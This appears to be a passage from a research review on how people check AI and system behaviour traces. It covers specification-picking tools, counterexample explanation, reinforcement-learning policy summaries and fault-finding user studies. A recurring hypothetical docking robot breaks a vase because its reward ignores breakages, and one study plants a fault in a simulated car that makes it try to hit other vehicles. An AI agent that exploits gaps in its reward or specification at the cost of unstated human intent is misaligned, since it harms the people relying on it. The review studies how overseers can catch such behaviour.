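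All four candidate expressions in the dates problem were wrong, and the right answer was to reject them all. Of the 50 people who saw only the list, 32 chose one anyway. Concrete strings exposed the faults quickly. Accepting 01/31/2026 as a valid date counts against three of the candidates, because one requires two-digit years and two don't allow January 31. Rejecting 99/99/2026 counts against the fourth, which accepts it.

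PICK's scores on the dates problem may be somewhat inflated, though. In the access-control study, which always included a correct policy, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to eliminate every candidate. A general tendency to reject too much, which lowers scores in that study, would raise them on the dates problem. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and treat it as a lead for further work. They also point out that eliminating every candidate is the safer failure, since the user knows something is wrong, whereas a person who picks a slightly wrong policy from a list may not find out until much later.

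### Why PICK asks little and forgives one mistake

Prasad and colleagues want to ask a moderate number of meaningful questions. They expect people who have to approve complicated formulas to click through them, as many do with security and medical alerts. They also expect people to make more mistakes as the number of questions grows, even if each question is simple.

A mistaken vote always counts against the correct candidate, because the user has either accepted a trace it forbids or rejected one it allows. Suppose a user has a fixed chance of misjudging each trace, independently of the others, and never corrects a vote. The correct candidate's chance of surviving is then:

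| Chance of misjudging a trace | Traces judged | Removal after one downvote | Removal after two downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 66% | 94% |
| 5% | 14 | 49% | 85% |
| 10% | 8 | 43% | 81% |
| 10% | 14 | 23% | 58% |

So if a single downvote removed a formula, even a fairly careful user would lose the correct one about half the time over 14 traces. Early trials of the regular-expression study used that rule, and large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. When the researchers raised the threshold to two downvotes, those shares fell by 27% on average.

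Tolerating a mistaken judgment requires more evidence, but PICK limits the extra work by applying each judgment to all candidates at once. Removing eight of nine candidates takes at least 16 downvotes, yet the typical successful participant on the nine-candidate problem judged only 14 traces. Sometimes too few examples separate the candidates to reach the number of downvotes needed for removal, as with two expressions that differ only on the empty string. In these cases, the current version of PICK lowers that threshold to the number of examples that can separate the candidates.

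Other tools calculate which questions will get the most information from each answer. Prasad and colleagues doubt that this helps much when the answers are unreliable. The question that best separates the candidates may also mean little to a person. The date 10-10-2012 could be ideal for telling two expressions apart, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also gets examples from the language model, which might include 22-04-2012.

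Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, argue for moving away from concrete examples. Their tool, Socrates, helps people choose between candidate programs by asking multiple-choice questions about general behavior, such as whether a table should have one row per user or one per original record. Users answered these questions 38% more accurately than those in earlier example-based methods. The tasks involved tables, structured data and images, where giving the right output for an example can be laborious, as when the user must say which faces to blur in a crowded photograph. Accepting or rejecting a finished trace is less work, so the advantage may be smaller for traces. General questions also require the user to imagine the cases they cover, which people did poorly in the capture-the-flag experiments.

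### What the candidates leave out

PICK deliberately shows an unwanted behavior only if some candidate specification forbids it and another allows it. Suppose the owner asks for a robot that goes to its dock, and every candidate is a version of "eventually reach the dock", some with a time limit and some without. The tool will show slow and fast runs. One of them might include a broken vase by chance, but the search doesn't target broken vases. Coverage of vase-breaking traces would be close to zero, and the owner could judge every trace correctly and still end up with a specification that lets the robot break vases.

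The dates problem doesn't test this situation, because each faulty expression disagreed with another one about the strings it got wrong. A fault that all the candidates shared would have been much harder to find. Asking several language models for candidates makes a shared omission less likely. PICK also lets users edit the examples and add their own, but that helps only if they think of the vase themselves.

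A larger set of candidates reduces the problem. The learning program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) considers every formula up to a given size, in some cases more than five million. In one example, the user wants a robot to follow each pickup with a delivery before the next pickup. At one stage, the program's leading candidate requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The program then shows the user a run with two pickups and one delivery, and the user rejects it, which rules that candidate out.

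The program identified all 36 target formulas in the experiments. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could present any sequence of events for labeling, and 2.5 when it could present only runs possible in a given environment. However, the "user" was another program that labeled every trace correctly. Each label immediately removed the formulas inconsistent with it, so a single mistake by a human user could remove the right one. The program also builds its formulas from a fixed list of events, so it cannot produce a rule about breakages unless "broken" is on that list.

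The traces also have to be short enough to judge. In the temporal-logic study, two or three states were enough to distinguish even long formulas, and an access request keeps the same simple form however large the policy grows. But short traces leave out context. The owner can't tell from a trace that records only "dock" and "broken" whether the robot broke an heirloom or a plastic pot. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because a person can judge a query's result only by checking it against the underlying data. They note that users of an earlier tool struggled with this even when the databases were small, and suggest that such cases would need smaller inputs, summaries or visualizations.

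## Explaining why a trace breaks its specification

The traces that PICK shows its users are only a few states long, but a counterexample from a model checker can have more than a hundred states, and most of the values may have nothing to do with the violation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) found 116 publications on making counterexamples easier to understand. One approach is to mark the values that caused the violation. Another is to find a similar run without the violation and show how the two differ.

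### Marking the values responsible

*Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, describes a feature of RuleBase PE, an IBM tool for verifying hardware designs. The feature puts red dots on the values in a counterexample that caused the violation. The tool's typical user is a verification engineer, who writes specifications for circuits that other people design. The engineer first needs to know at which step the formula failed and which of its conditions failed. The formula and the trace are enough to answer both questions, without any knowledge of how the circuit works inside.

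An obvious test for a cause is to change one value and see whether the violation goes away. This doesn't work when several things are wrong at once. Suppose a rule requires signals a, b and c to be on at every step, and all three are off at the start. Switching on any one of them still leaves the rule broken, so the test finds no cause at all. Beer and colleagues therefore adapt a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows other changes first:

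- Only the part of the trace up to the first certain violation counts, meaning the first step after which nothing that follows could rescue the formula.
- A value is *critical* if switching it, and nothing else, removes the violation.
- A value is a *cause* if it is critical already, or becomes critical after switching some other values. Those other switches must leave the formula violated, and each must go in a direction that could help to satisfy it.

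In the example, switching on b and c leaves the rule broken, and a is then critical. The same reasoning applies to b and c, so all three get a red dot.

This example uses the rule "every request is granted at the next step", written G (request ⇒ X grant). In the invented trace below, 1 means on, 0 means off, and bold type stands for a red dot.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
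| request | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grant | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The request at step 1 needed a grant at step 2, but the grant came a step late. The violation is certain by step 2, so later steps don't count. That leaves four values whose switching might help:

- *The request at step 1.* Without it, steps 0 to 2 contain no violation, so it is a cause.
- *The missing grant at step 2.* Adding it also removes the violation, so it is a cause too.
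- *The missing grant at step 1.* This would matter only if there had been a request at step 0. The definition doesn't allow adding one, because an extra request can only make the rule harder to satisfy. It is not a cause.
- *The missing grant at step 0.* No earlier request could have called for it, so it is not a cause either.

The circuit breaks the rule again when it ignores the request at step 4, but the values involved get no dots. Beer and colleagues explain only the first violation because, in their experience, it interests users most, and because fewer dots are easier to read.

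Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. RuleBase PE instead uses an approximation that takes time proportional to the length of the formula and of the trace. It can mark too many values, though Beer and colleagues found that it gave the exact set on practical examples. An earlier draft, *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), states that the dots make counterexamples substantially quicker to understand, but it gives no measurements.

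The dots mark where the trace breaks the rule, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the error is in the circuit, the model or the rule.

### Comparing with the nearest passing run

*Error Explanation and Fault Localization with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2005) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a cause is something that makes a difference. To decide whether one event caused another, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the first event didn't happen and checks whether the second still happens. Groce replaces possible worlds with runs of a program, which a computer can search and compare exactly.

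The distance between two runs a and b is the number of values on which they differ:

d(a, b) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n)

Here Δ(i) is 0 if the i-th value is the same in both runs and 1 otherwise. Two runs can take different branches, so to keep them comparable, the software unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives every assignment in the program its own entry, even if the run never reaches it. A solver then looks for the passing run with the smallest distance from the counterexample.

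Groce's first example is a short program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers, which it calls "least" and "most". The specification requires least ≤ most at the end. Line 9 checks whether the second number is smaller than "least". If it is, line 10 should store it in "least", but by mistake stores it in "most". With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program ends with least = 1 and most = 0, which is a violation. The solver finds a passing run with the inputs 1, 1 and 1, at a distance of 5:

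| Value | Failing run | Passing run |
|---|---|---|
| Second input | 0 | 1 |
| What line 6 would store in "most" | 0 | 1 |
| Line 9: is the second input smaller than "least"? | yes | no |
| What line 10 would store in "most" | 0 | 1 |
| Final value of "most" | 0 | 1 |

The difference at line 6 is irrelevant because neither run executes that line, and a further step in Groce's method removes such differences. The change at line 9 is useful because it means the passing run skips the faulty line. But the passing run doesn't show what the program should have done with the inputs 1, 0 and 1.

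An explanation that compares a counterexample with the nearest passing run can be useless if that run passes only because the rule no longer applies. In 2004, Groce, Kroening and Lerda, in *Understanding Counterexamples with explain*, analyzed a 112-state counterexample from aircraft collision-avoidance code. The code had broken a rule of the form "under these conditions, this result must not occur". The nearest passing run differed in one input, which meant the conditions no longer held, so the comparison gave the user no information about the fault.

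The user had to add an assumption that kept the conditions true and run the tool again. This time the explanation led the user to a comparison between two values that were both 500 in the failing run. The programmer had written ">" where "≥" was needed, and the model checker found no violation once this was corrected. In another case, the tool narrowed a 127-state counterexample down to a single faulty line in a 2,991-line piece of an operating system.

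Groce concludes that only a person can tell whether an explanation is good. A specification may classify every run correctly without showing which passing run is relevant to a particular failure. Several passing runs may also be at the same distance from the failing run, in which case the tool picks one arbitrarily.

### Finding the responsible part of a signal

For continuous signals, such as speed and distance, an explanation has to identify stretches of time. A common approach is to look for a small part of the trace that guarantees the violation regardless of the rest. The operators in the formula determine which part that is.

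| Violated formula | What is enough to guarantee the violation |
|---|---|
| G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) | One moment in the first 20 seconds when the speed is above 120 |
| F[0,10] (distance to dock ≤ 0.5) | The whole window, because docking at any moment would have satisfied the formula |
| φ ∧ ψ | The part that breaks φ or the part that breaks ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | The part that breaks φ together with the part that breaks ψ |
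| G (request ⇒ F[0,5] grant) | The moment of one unanswered request and the five seconds from then on |

When a trace breaks the speed limit, a tool can take the reviewer straight to the moment with the lowest margin, which it already found when calculating robustness. But if a robot never reaches its dock, the tool can only highlight the entire window, which is correct but doesn't narrow anything down.

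In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) mention several diagnostic tools, some of which follow a violation back to the components of the simulated model where it began. They argue that engineers also need to know which inputs triggered the failure and what change would have prevented it. Their tool, DeCaF, treats the system as a black box and searches for small input changes that turn a failing run into a passing one. It checks each change in the simulator, then summarizes the successful ones as a condition on the inputs.

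In one example, the engine of a simulated car exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds. DeCaF describes the throttle over 50 seconds by seven values and the brake by three. It obtains a passing run by changing two throttle values and one brake value, and summarizes the result as follows:

- the throttle stays at or below 54.5 for the first 7 seconds;
- the throttle stays at or below 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds;
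- the brake stays at or above 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.

If the requirement covers only the first ten seconds, as the description suggests, the last two conditions cannot matter, because nothing the driver does after that can affect whether the requirement is met.

To test for such surplus changes, Ghazal and colleagues first ran DeCaF on 402 failing inputs from three simulated systems. Its most successful version found a change that removed the failure for 82% of the inputs, averaged over the systems. The researchers then undid the changes to one input signal at a time and checked whether the failure came back. By this test, the changes were necessary in 100% of cases for a cruise control system, 53% for the car with the automatic transmission, and 13% for a group of five cars following one another. Conditions derived from these changes were not fully reliable either. When they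 varied the changed inputs within the stated limits, about 29% of the new runs still failed.

DeCaF measures similarity by inputs alone, which Groce had advised against. If a system ignores everything after an "abort" command, then replacing the first command with "abort" is a tiny change that prevents almost any later failure without explaining it. In Groce's tests, counting only differences in inputs was worse at locating faults in the code. DeCaF has a different purpose, since its users may have no access to the code, but it can give similarly unhelpful answers. In the cruise control example, a car gets too close to the one ahead, and DeCaF finds that this wouldn't have happened if the car ahead had braked more gently. A reviewer then has to decide whether the system is meant to cope with harder braking.

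Ghazal and colleagues read through all the explanations that DeCaF generated and judged them meaningful, but they did not test them on other engineers.

### What the Bosch engineers understood

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), several of whom also wrote the 2021 review, tested an explanation method on engineers. For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, they surveyed 41 engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch and then ran an experiment with 13. Both parts concerned inconsistent specifications, in which the requirements for a system's components don't together satisfy the requirement for the whole system.

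In the survey, 30 of the 41 respondents said that finding such inconsistencies was at least slightly hard. When asked how hard it was to understand an inconsistency once they had found it, 30 of the 39 who answered said much the same, as did seven of the 11 self-described experts in formal methods. Most respondents still favored the methods, and 34 of the 41 thought them usable in real development.

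The 13 engineers in the experiment all had some knowledge of formal methods. They first studied a model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. They then watched a video about the researchers' explanation method and, within 15 days of the first task, studied an explanation for a power-steering system that Bosch sells. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements in structured English and the components they belonged to, highlighted the faulty state, and gave the value the system should have had there.

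| Engineers (of 13) who … | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
| felt they had understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| gave a correct reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| named the behavior expected instead | 4 | 7 |

The rows on reasons and fixes count only engineers who had found at least some of the inconsistent requirements.

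The study had no control group because the researchers did not expect to find the 30 to 40 qualified people they wanted for a full experiment. The engineers may therefore have improved for reasons other than the explanation, such as practice from answering the same questions a second time. They also knew that the researchers had developed the method, which may have made their opinions more favorable. A control group that saw raw output for both systems would have shown how much people improve without any explanation.

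Other features of the design put the explanation at a disadvantage. The steering system was deliberately harder than the airbag system. Seven engineers called it difficult, whereas 11 had said the airbag system was not difficult. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output, which a model checker doesn't do. So the real benefit could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

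Some rows are also more informative than others. The explanation stated which components and requirements were in conflict, so engineers could copy those answers. They had to work out a fix themselves, and the number who managed it rose from four to nine. The published totals don't show how each engineer's answers changed. In the most favorable case, five engineers improved and none got worse, and a split that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The rise from four to 11 correct reasons is stronger evidence, because the corresponding figure is under 2%.

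Four engineers expected to use the method in their own projects, five were doubtful or opposed, and four had no opinion. The main objection was that it didn't fit their existing tools and processes.

The engineers also knew that both traces contained a real violation, so their scores measure how well they understood a known problem. Because they never had to tell unwanted traces from acceptable ones, the experiment does not show how often reviewers catch violations or raise false alarms.

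Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed 116 publications and noted a lack of user studies. Groce calls error explanation "to some extent a fundamentally psychological problem" and argues that a logically sound explanation misses the point if it doesn't help programmers. But Groce's experiments measured how closely the tool's output pointed to the faulty code, and left user studies for future work.

### When there is no violation to explain

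All these methods start from a violation, so they are of little help with an unwanted trace that satisfies its specification, such as the run in which the robot docks, keeps clear of people and breaks a vase.

By Beer and colleagues' definition, a value can be a cause only if switching it can change whether the formula holds. The robot's formula doesn't mention the vase, so switching "broken" to "intact" never changes the result, and the vase can never get a red dot. RuleBase PE also puts dots on witness traces. According to the earlier draft, it treats a witness trace as a counterexample to a second formula, written so that the trace breaks it. If that formula also refers only to the dock and the person, the dots will show how the robot met its specification and leave the vase unmarked.

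Groce's method fails for a simpler reason. The robot's run passes, so the nearest passing run is the run itself, and the list of differences is empty. Signal diagnostics likewise have no failing segment to find, and DeCaF has no failing input to repair.

The same gap affects traces that do break the specification. If the robot passes too close to a person and also breaks the vase, the dots appear only on the distance to the person. Beer and colleagues tell users that they can ignore signals outside the formula when working out how it failed. That is sound advice for their purpose, but a reviewer judging the whole run against the intent can't ignore those signals. Highlighting might even make such a reviewer less likely to notice the vase, but none of the studies above tested this.

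A natural remedy is to keep Groce's comparison but replace the passing run with an intended one. Suppose the reviewer has a run in which the robot goes around the vase. Both runs last seven steps, and the log records the robot's position and the state of the vase at each step. If the positions differ at five steps, and the vase is broken in only one of the runs for the last five steps, the distance between the runs is 10. The vase accounts for half the differences, even though the specification doesn't mention it.

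This asks more of the reviewer than the original method does. A computer can search for the nearest passing run because a formula defines "passing", but nothing comparable defines "intended", so a person has to supply or approve the run used for comparison. They have to check that run carefully, because if they fail to notice that the robot broke the vase in it, the comparison will show no difference in the vase. The reviewer must then decide which of the ten differences matter, since the tool doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a harmless detour. Someone must also have decided beforehand to log the state of the vase. If the log contains only positions, the comparison will show the detour but not the reason for it.

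Despite these demands, comparison can help a reviewer who hasn't noticed anything wrong. A tool could keep a collection of approved runs and compare each new trace with the nearest one. A broken vase would then appear in the list of differences even if nobody had thought to check for one. But long traces differ in many harmless ways, and a small collection may contain nothing similar. The matched pairs that helped people in the experiments by Dyer and colleagues were small diagrams, not long logs.

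Comparison is more reliably useful when the reviewer already objects to a trace, because it can show which variable the specification lacks. The engineers can then add the clause G ¬broken. After that, any trace in which the robot breaks something is a counterexample, and the red dot marks the breakage.

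## Showing selected moments of a trained agent's behavior

Comparing a run with an approved one is easiest when both are short. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, such as a program that plays a video game or drives a simulated car, can produce thousands of steps, most of them uneventful. Someone who watches from the beginning may lose interest before anything important happens. Researchers therefore often show people a *policy summary*, a few short clips of the agent in action. (A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions.)

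These summaries leave out nearly all of an agent's simulated behavior. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) simulated each highway-driving agent 2,000 times and summarized its behavior in eight 21-step clips. If every run lasted the full 80 steps, a summary contained 168 of 160,000 steps, or about 0.1%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on how the software picks the clips.

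### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm for finding the moments when the choice of action matters most. Later work still uses it as a baseline, including *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries.

The algorithm relies on *action values*, which many agents learn during training. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

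I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If two turns lead to the same arrival time, choosing between them is unimportant. Missing a highway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap there is large. HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the simulation runs:

1. It calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches.
2. It adds the state if the summary has room, or if the state is more important than the least important one already included, which it then replaces.
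3. It saves the steps just before and after that state as context.
4. It ignores the next few dozen steps, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir's experiments used five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed an important state, the 29 states before it and the 10 after it.

The most important states may all look alike, such as five narrow escapes from the same kind of danger. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, and replaces it if the new state is more important. This leaves room for less important states that look different.

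### The vase that the summary leaves out

Suppose the designers of the docking robot give it 20 points for reaching the dock, −1 for each move and −30 for coming within 1 m of a person. A fall down the stairs ends the run. The reward doesn't mention breakages. The robot can move one square in any of four directions or stand still, and the dock is nine moves away in a straight line. After perfect training, its action values would be as follows:

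| Step | Situation | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty hall | Go on: 11 | Back away: 9 | 2 |
| 3 | Person to the left | Go on: 13 | Move toward the person: −19 | 32 |
| 5 | Vase straight ahead | Go on and break it: 15 | Back away or go around: 13 | 2 |
| 7 | Stairs to the right | Go on: 17 | Fall: −1 | 18 |
| 9 | Beside the dock | Dock: 19 | Back away: 17 | 2 |

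At step 5, for instance, the robot needs five more moves, so continuing is worth 20 − 5 = 15. Going around the vase takes two extra moves, so it is worth 13. At the even-numbered steps, the worst action also wastes two moves, so the gap is again 2.

A summary of two clips, with one step of context on each side, would show steps 2 to 4 and steps 6 to 8. The reviewer would see the robot pass the person and the stairs safely, but would not see the broken vase. A third clip might not help, because the step with the vase ranks the same as uneventful steps such as the first and the last.

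Now suppose the designers add a 30-point penalty for breakages and retrain the robot. At step 5, going around the vase becomes the best action, still worth 13, and breaking it becomes the worst, worth 15 − 30 = −15. The gap grows to 28, so the summary now includes the vase instead of the stairs, but the clip shows the robot going around it. The summary includes the vase only after someone has thought of breakages and put them in the reward.

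Amir and Amir acknowledge that because importance depends on the agent's own values, a poorly trained agent may not give a large gap to states that people would consider important. The vase example shows that good training doesn't solve this, since the robot's values are exactly right for its reward. Amir and Amir suggest combining the values of several agents, but this would help only if at least one agent's reward covered breakages.

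The step that breaks the vase could still get into a summary by chance, as context for a more important state. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might also keep it if its similarity measure includes the vase. If the reward function gives too much reward for some unwanted behavior, exploiting that error may create a large gap and appear in the clips. The method is most likely to omit side effects that the reward ignores.

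Other ways of choosing clips have different gaps in coverage:

- *Best minus second-best.* Septon and colleagues used this measure for Pacman, where some actions are redundant. It doesn't help with the robot, because standing still for one move is always the second-best action and costs one point, so every step scores 1.
- *Random clips.* A random three-step clip can start at any of the first seven steps of the robot's run, and three of those seven clips include step 5. Two clips chosen independently would therefore show the breakage 67% of the time. But if the vase broke in only one run in 1,000, two clips drawn from all the runs would show it less than 0.1% of the time.
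- *Disagreements.* *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects moments at which two agents would act differently. A comparison with a more careful robot would lead straight to the vase, but somebody has to supply the careful robot.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also considers more than the value gap, to convey an agent's limitations as well as its abilities.

### Picking the better player

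Amir and Amir tested their summaries on people recruited online, who watched clips of three agents playing Ms. Pacman. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better one.

In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. These opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. A second experiment, with 48 participants, confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS worked better than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the two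 weaker agents.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When comparing the two stronger agents in the first experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

Choosing the better player is also a different task from finding unwanted behavior. The "better" agent was the one with the higher score, and a robot that breaks a vase to save two moves scores higher than one that goes around it. People could therefore choose correctly every time without noticing any faults.

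### Saliency maps and reward bars

Some displays are meant to show why the agent acts as it does. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's next action. *Reward bars* split an action's value into the kinds of reward the agent expects. For the robot at step 5, the bars for going straight on would show +20 for docking, −5 for moves and 0 for approaching a person, with no bar for the vase.

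Early results for saliency maps were modest. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people judged whether a map matched a Pacman video they had just seen. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) questioned whether such maps usefully explain an agent's behavior.

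Septon and colleagues tested reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS, separately and together, with 127 people for the highway game and 159 for Pacman. Participants had to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred driving fast or changing lanes. Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped overall only in Pacman. One highway agent valued speed only somewhat more than changing lanes. People who saw both displays identified this preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars on randomly chosen moments and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The more accurate groups were not consistently more confident or satisfied.

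In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what a Ms. Pacman agent was trying to do. The researchers had trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, choosing from the same list of goals.

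| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the video produced accuracy clearly above the 25% expected from guessing for all four goals. The reward chart did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. Across all the explanations, about 37% of people's 182 "very confident" answers were correct, barely above their overall average of 35%.

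This task is closer to trace review than picking the better player is, because a reviewer also wants to know whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Even with the video, participants recognized the agent that was trying to die in only 45% of their answers, and in about one in five they said it was trying to survive. They also chose from a list that included the right goal, which a reviewer looking for unexpected behavior would not have. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

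Participants' ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar mismatch among 20 people who used two kinds of summary of a team of agents. They answered questions about the team's coordination more accurately with the paper's new summaries than with the other kind, but showed only a limited preference for the new ones.

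### Counting the faults that people find

People cannot find some faults by watching an agent play. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a Space Invaders agent that received no information about its own ship's position. It scored almost as well as a normal agent, and people could not tell the two apart from their play. Other defects were obvious. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of its time hiding.

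Displays of an agent's values can expose some hidden faults. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training follow an agent through 14 decisions in a strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than those who saw neither.

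The agent also had a fault the researchers hadn't planned. It expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it was attacking enemies. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, mentioned this. The researchers had asked people to describe the agent rather than look for faults, so this count doesn't measure how reliably people catch them.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked reviewers to find faults and counted how many they found. They adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed for assessing people's decisions. For each decision, a reviewer considers what was supposed to happen, what happened and why, and what to learn from it.

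The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but none with AI. They watched an agent play a custom version of StarCraft II and examined diagrams of how it had planned two of its moves. Each diagram showed several possible actions, the states the agent predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two units in a round when the rules allow only one. In another, two nearly identical moves had opposite predicted outcomes.

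Everyone saw the same diagrams, but 33 people used the review method and 32 did not. Those using the method had to explain why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
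| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The review method nearly tripled the catch rate, which is the share of bugs found, with partial credit for people who only located a bug or only described it. More people found each of the ten bugs with the method than without it. Participants who used the method also spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than from the questions.

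Even so, the better group missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, under conditions that were in some ways favorable. Khanna and colleagues had told participants that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. They had also exaggerated some bugs that were too subtle for people in earlier trials. However, they think the two-hour sessions were too short for participants to find everything.

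The low share of matching reports is harder to interpret. The researchers told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," but gave credit only for the ten known bugs, which were objective errors such as broken game rules. A participant who reported a poor strategic decision may have been right about what a good player would want but still received no credit. The share also isn't a false alarm rate, because calculating one would require a count of the acceptable items that participants could have flagged.

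The bugs were in the agent's predictions, so the experiment measures how well people check displayed reasoning, not how well they spot unwanted behavior in a recording. A wrong prediction may still lead to a good move, and the docking robot can break the vase even if it predicts everything about its route correctly.

### Letting reviewers ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) later tested fault-finding with a tool that lets people request clips from recordings instead of receiving a fixed selection. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, for example "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4". The tool turns the request into a temporal-logic formula and searches a library of recordings for matches. In a first study, people without training in logic matched requests to clips and descriptions with about 90% accuracy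 on four of six questions.

The second study involved 13 graduate students and a simulated car with a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then began trying to hit other vehicles. Participants watched two videos of this, learned what the fault was, and suggested what might trigger it. Eight participants then checked their ideas with ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

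| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger before checking | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

With so few people, the difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the correct answer for a vaguer one, and all five complained that they had no control over which clips they saw. Some wanted to see more of what led up to key moments, because the clips tended to show the car close to a crash but not necessarily what triggered it. The gap between the best and worst actions should be large near a crash, but the cause may lie several seconds earlier.

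ASQ-IT makes it easier to test a suspicion than to form one, and these participants already knew what the fault was. Its menus also contain only conditions that a domain expert chose in advance, so if "broken" isn't among them, reviewers can't search for breakages directly. A broad request can still reveal them. Clips of the robot traveling from the hall to the dock would show the broken vase, whereas clips of its encounters with people might not.

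## Sorting many failures into types: protocol attacks and aircraft near-collisions

A tool such as ASQ-IT finds clips that match a request, but the reviewer has to know what to request. When a search has produced hundreds of failures, software can sort them into types so that a reviewer reads only a few traces of each. Many failures are copies or near copies. In one experiment in *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, an average of 33.0 out of 36.8 failures were exact replays. A program can easily remove exact copies, but it is harder to decide when two traces that differ in detail show the same kind of behavior.

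### What grouping does to the odds

Suppose a search records 1,000 traces, and 12 of them show the same unwanted behavior. If a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance that all 12 are among the 950 unread traces is (950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (939/989), or about 54%. The reviewer therefore sees at least one with a probability of about 46%. Grouping can make this much better or much worse:

| How the reviewer picks traces | Chance of seeing at least one of the 12 |
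|---|---|
| 50 at random from all 1,000 | 46% |
| One from each group, when the 12 form their own group | 100% |
| One from each group, when the 12 sit in a group of 200 | 6% |
| Five from each of ten groups, when the 12 sit in a group of 200 | 27% |

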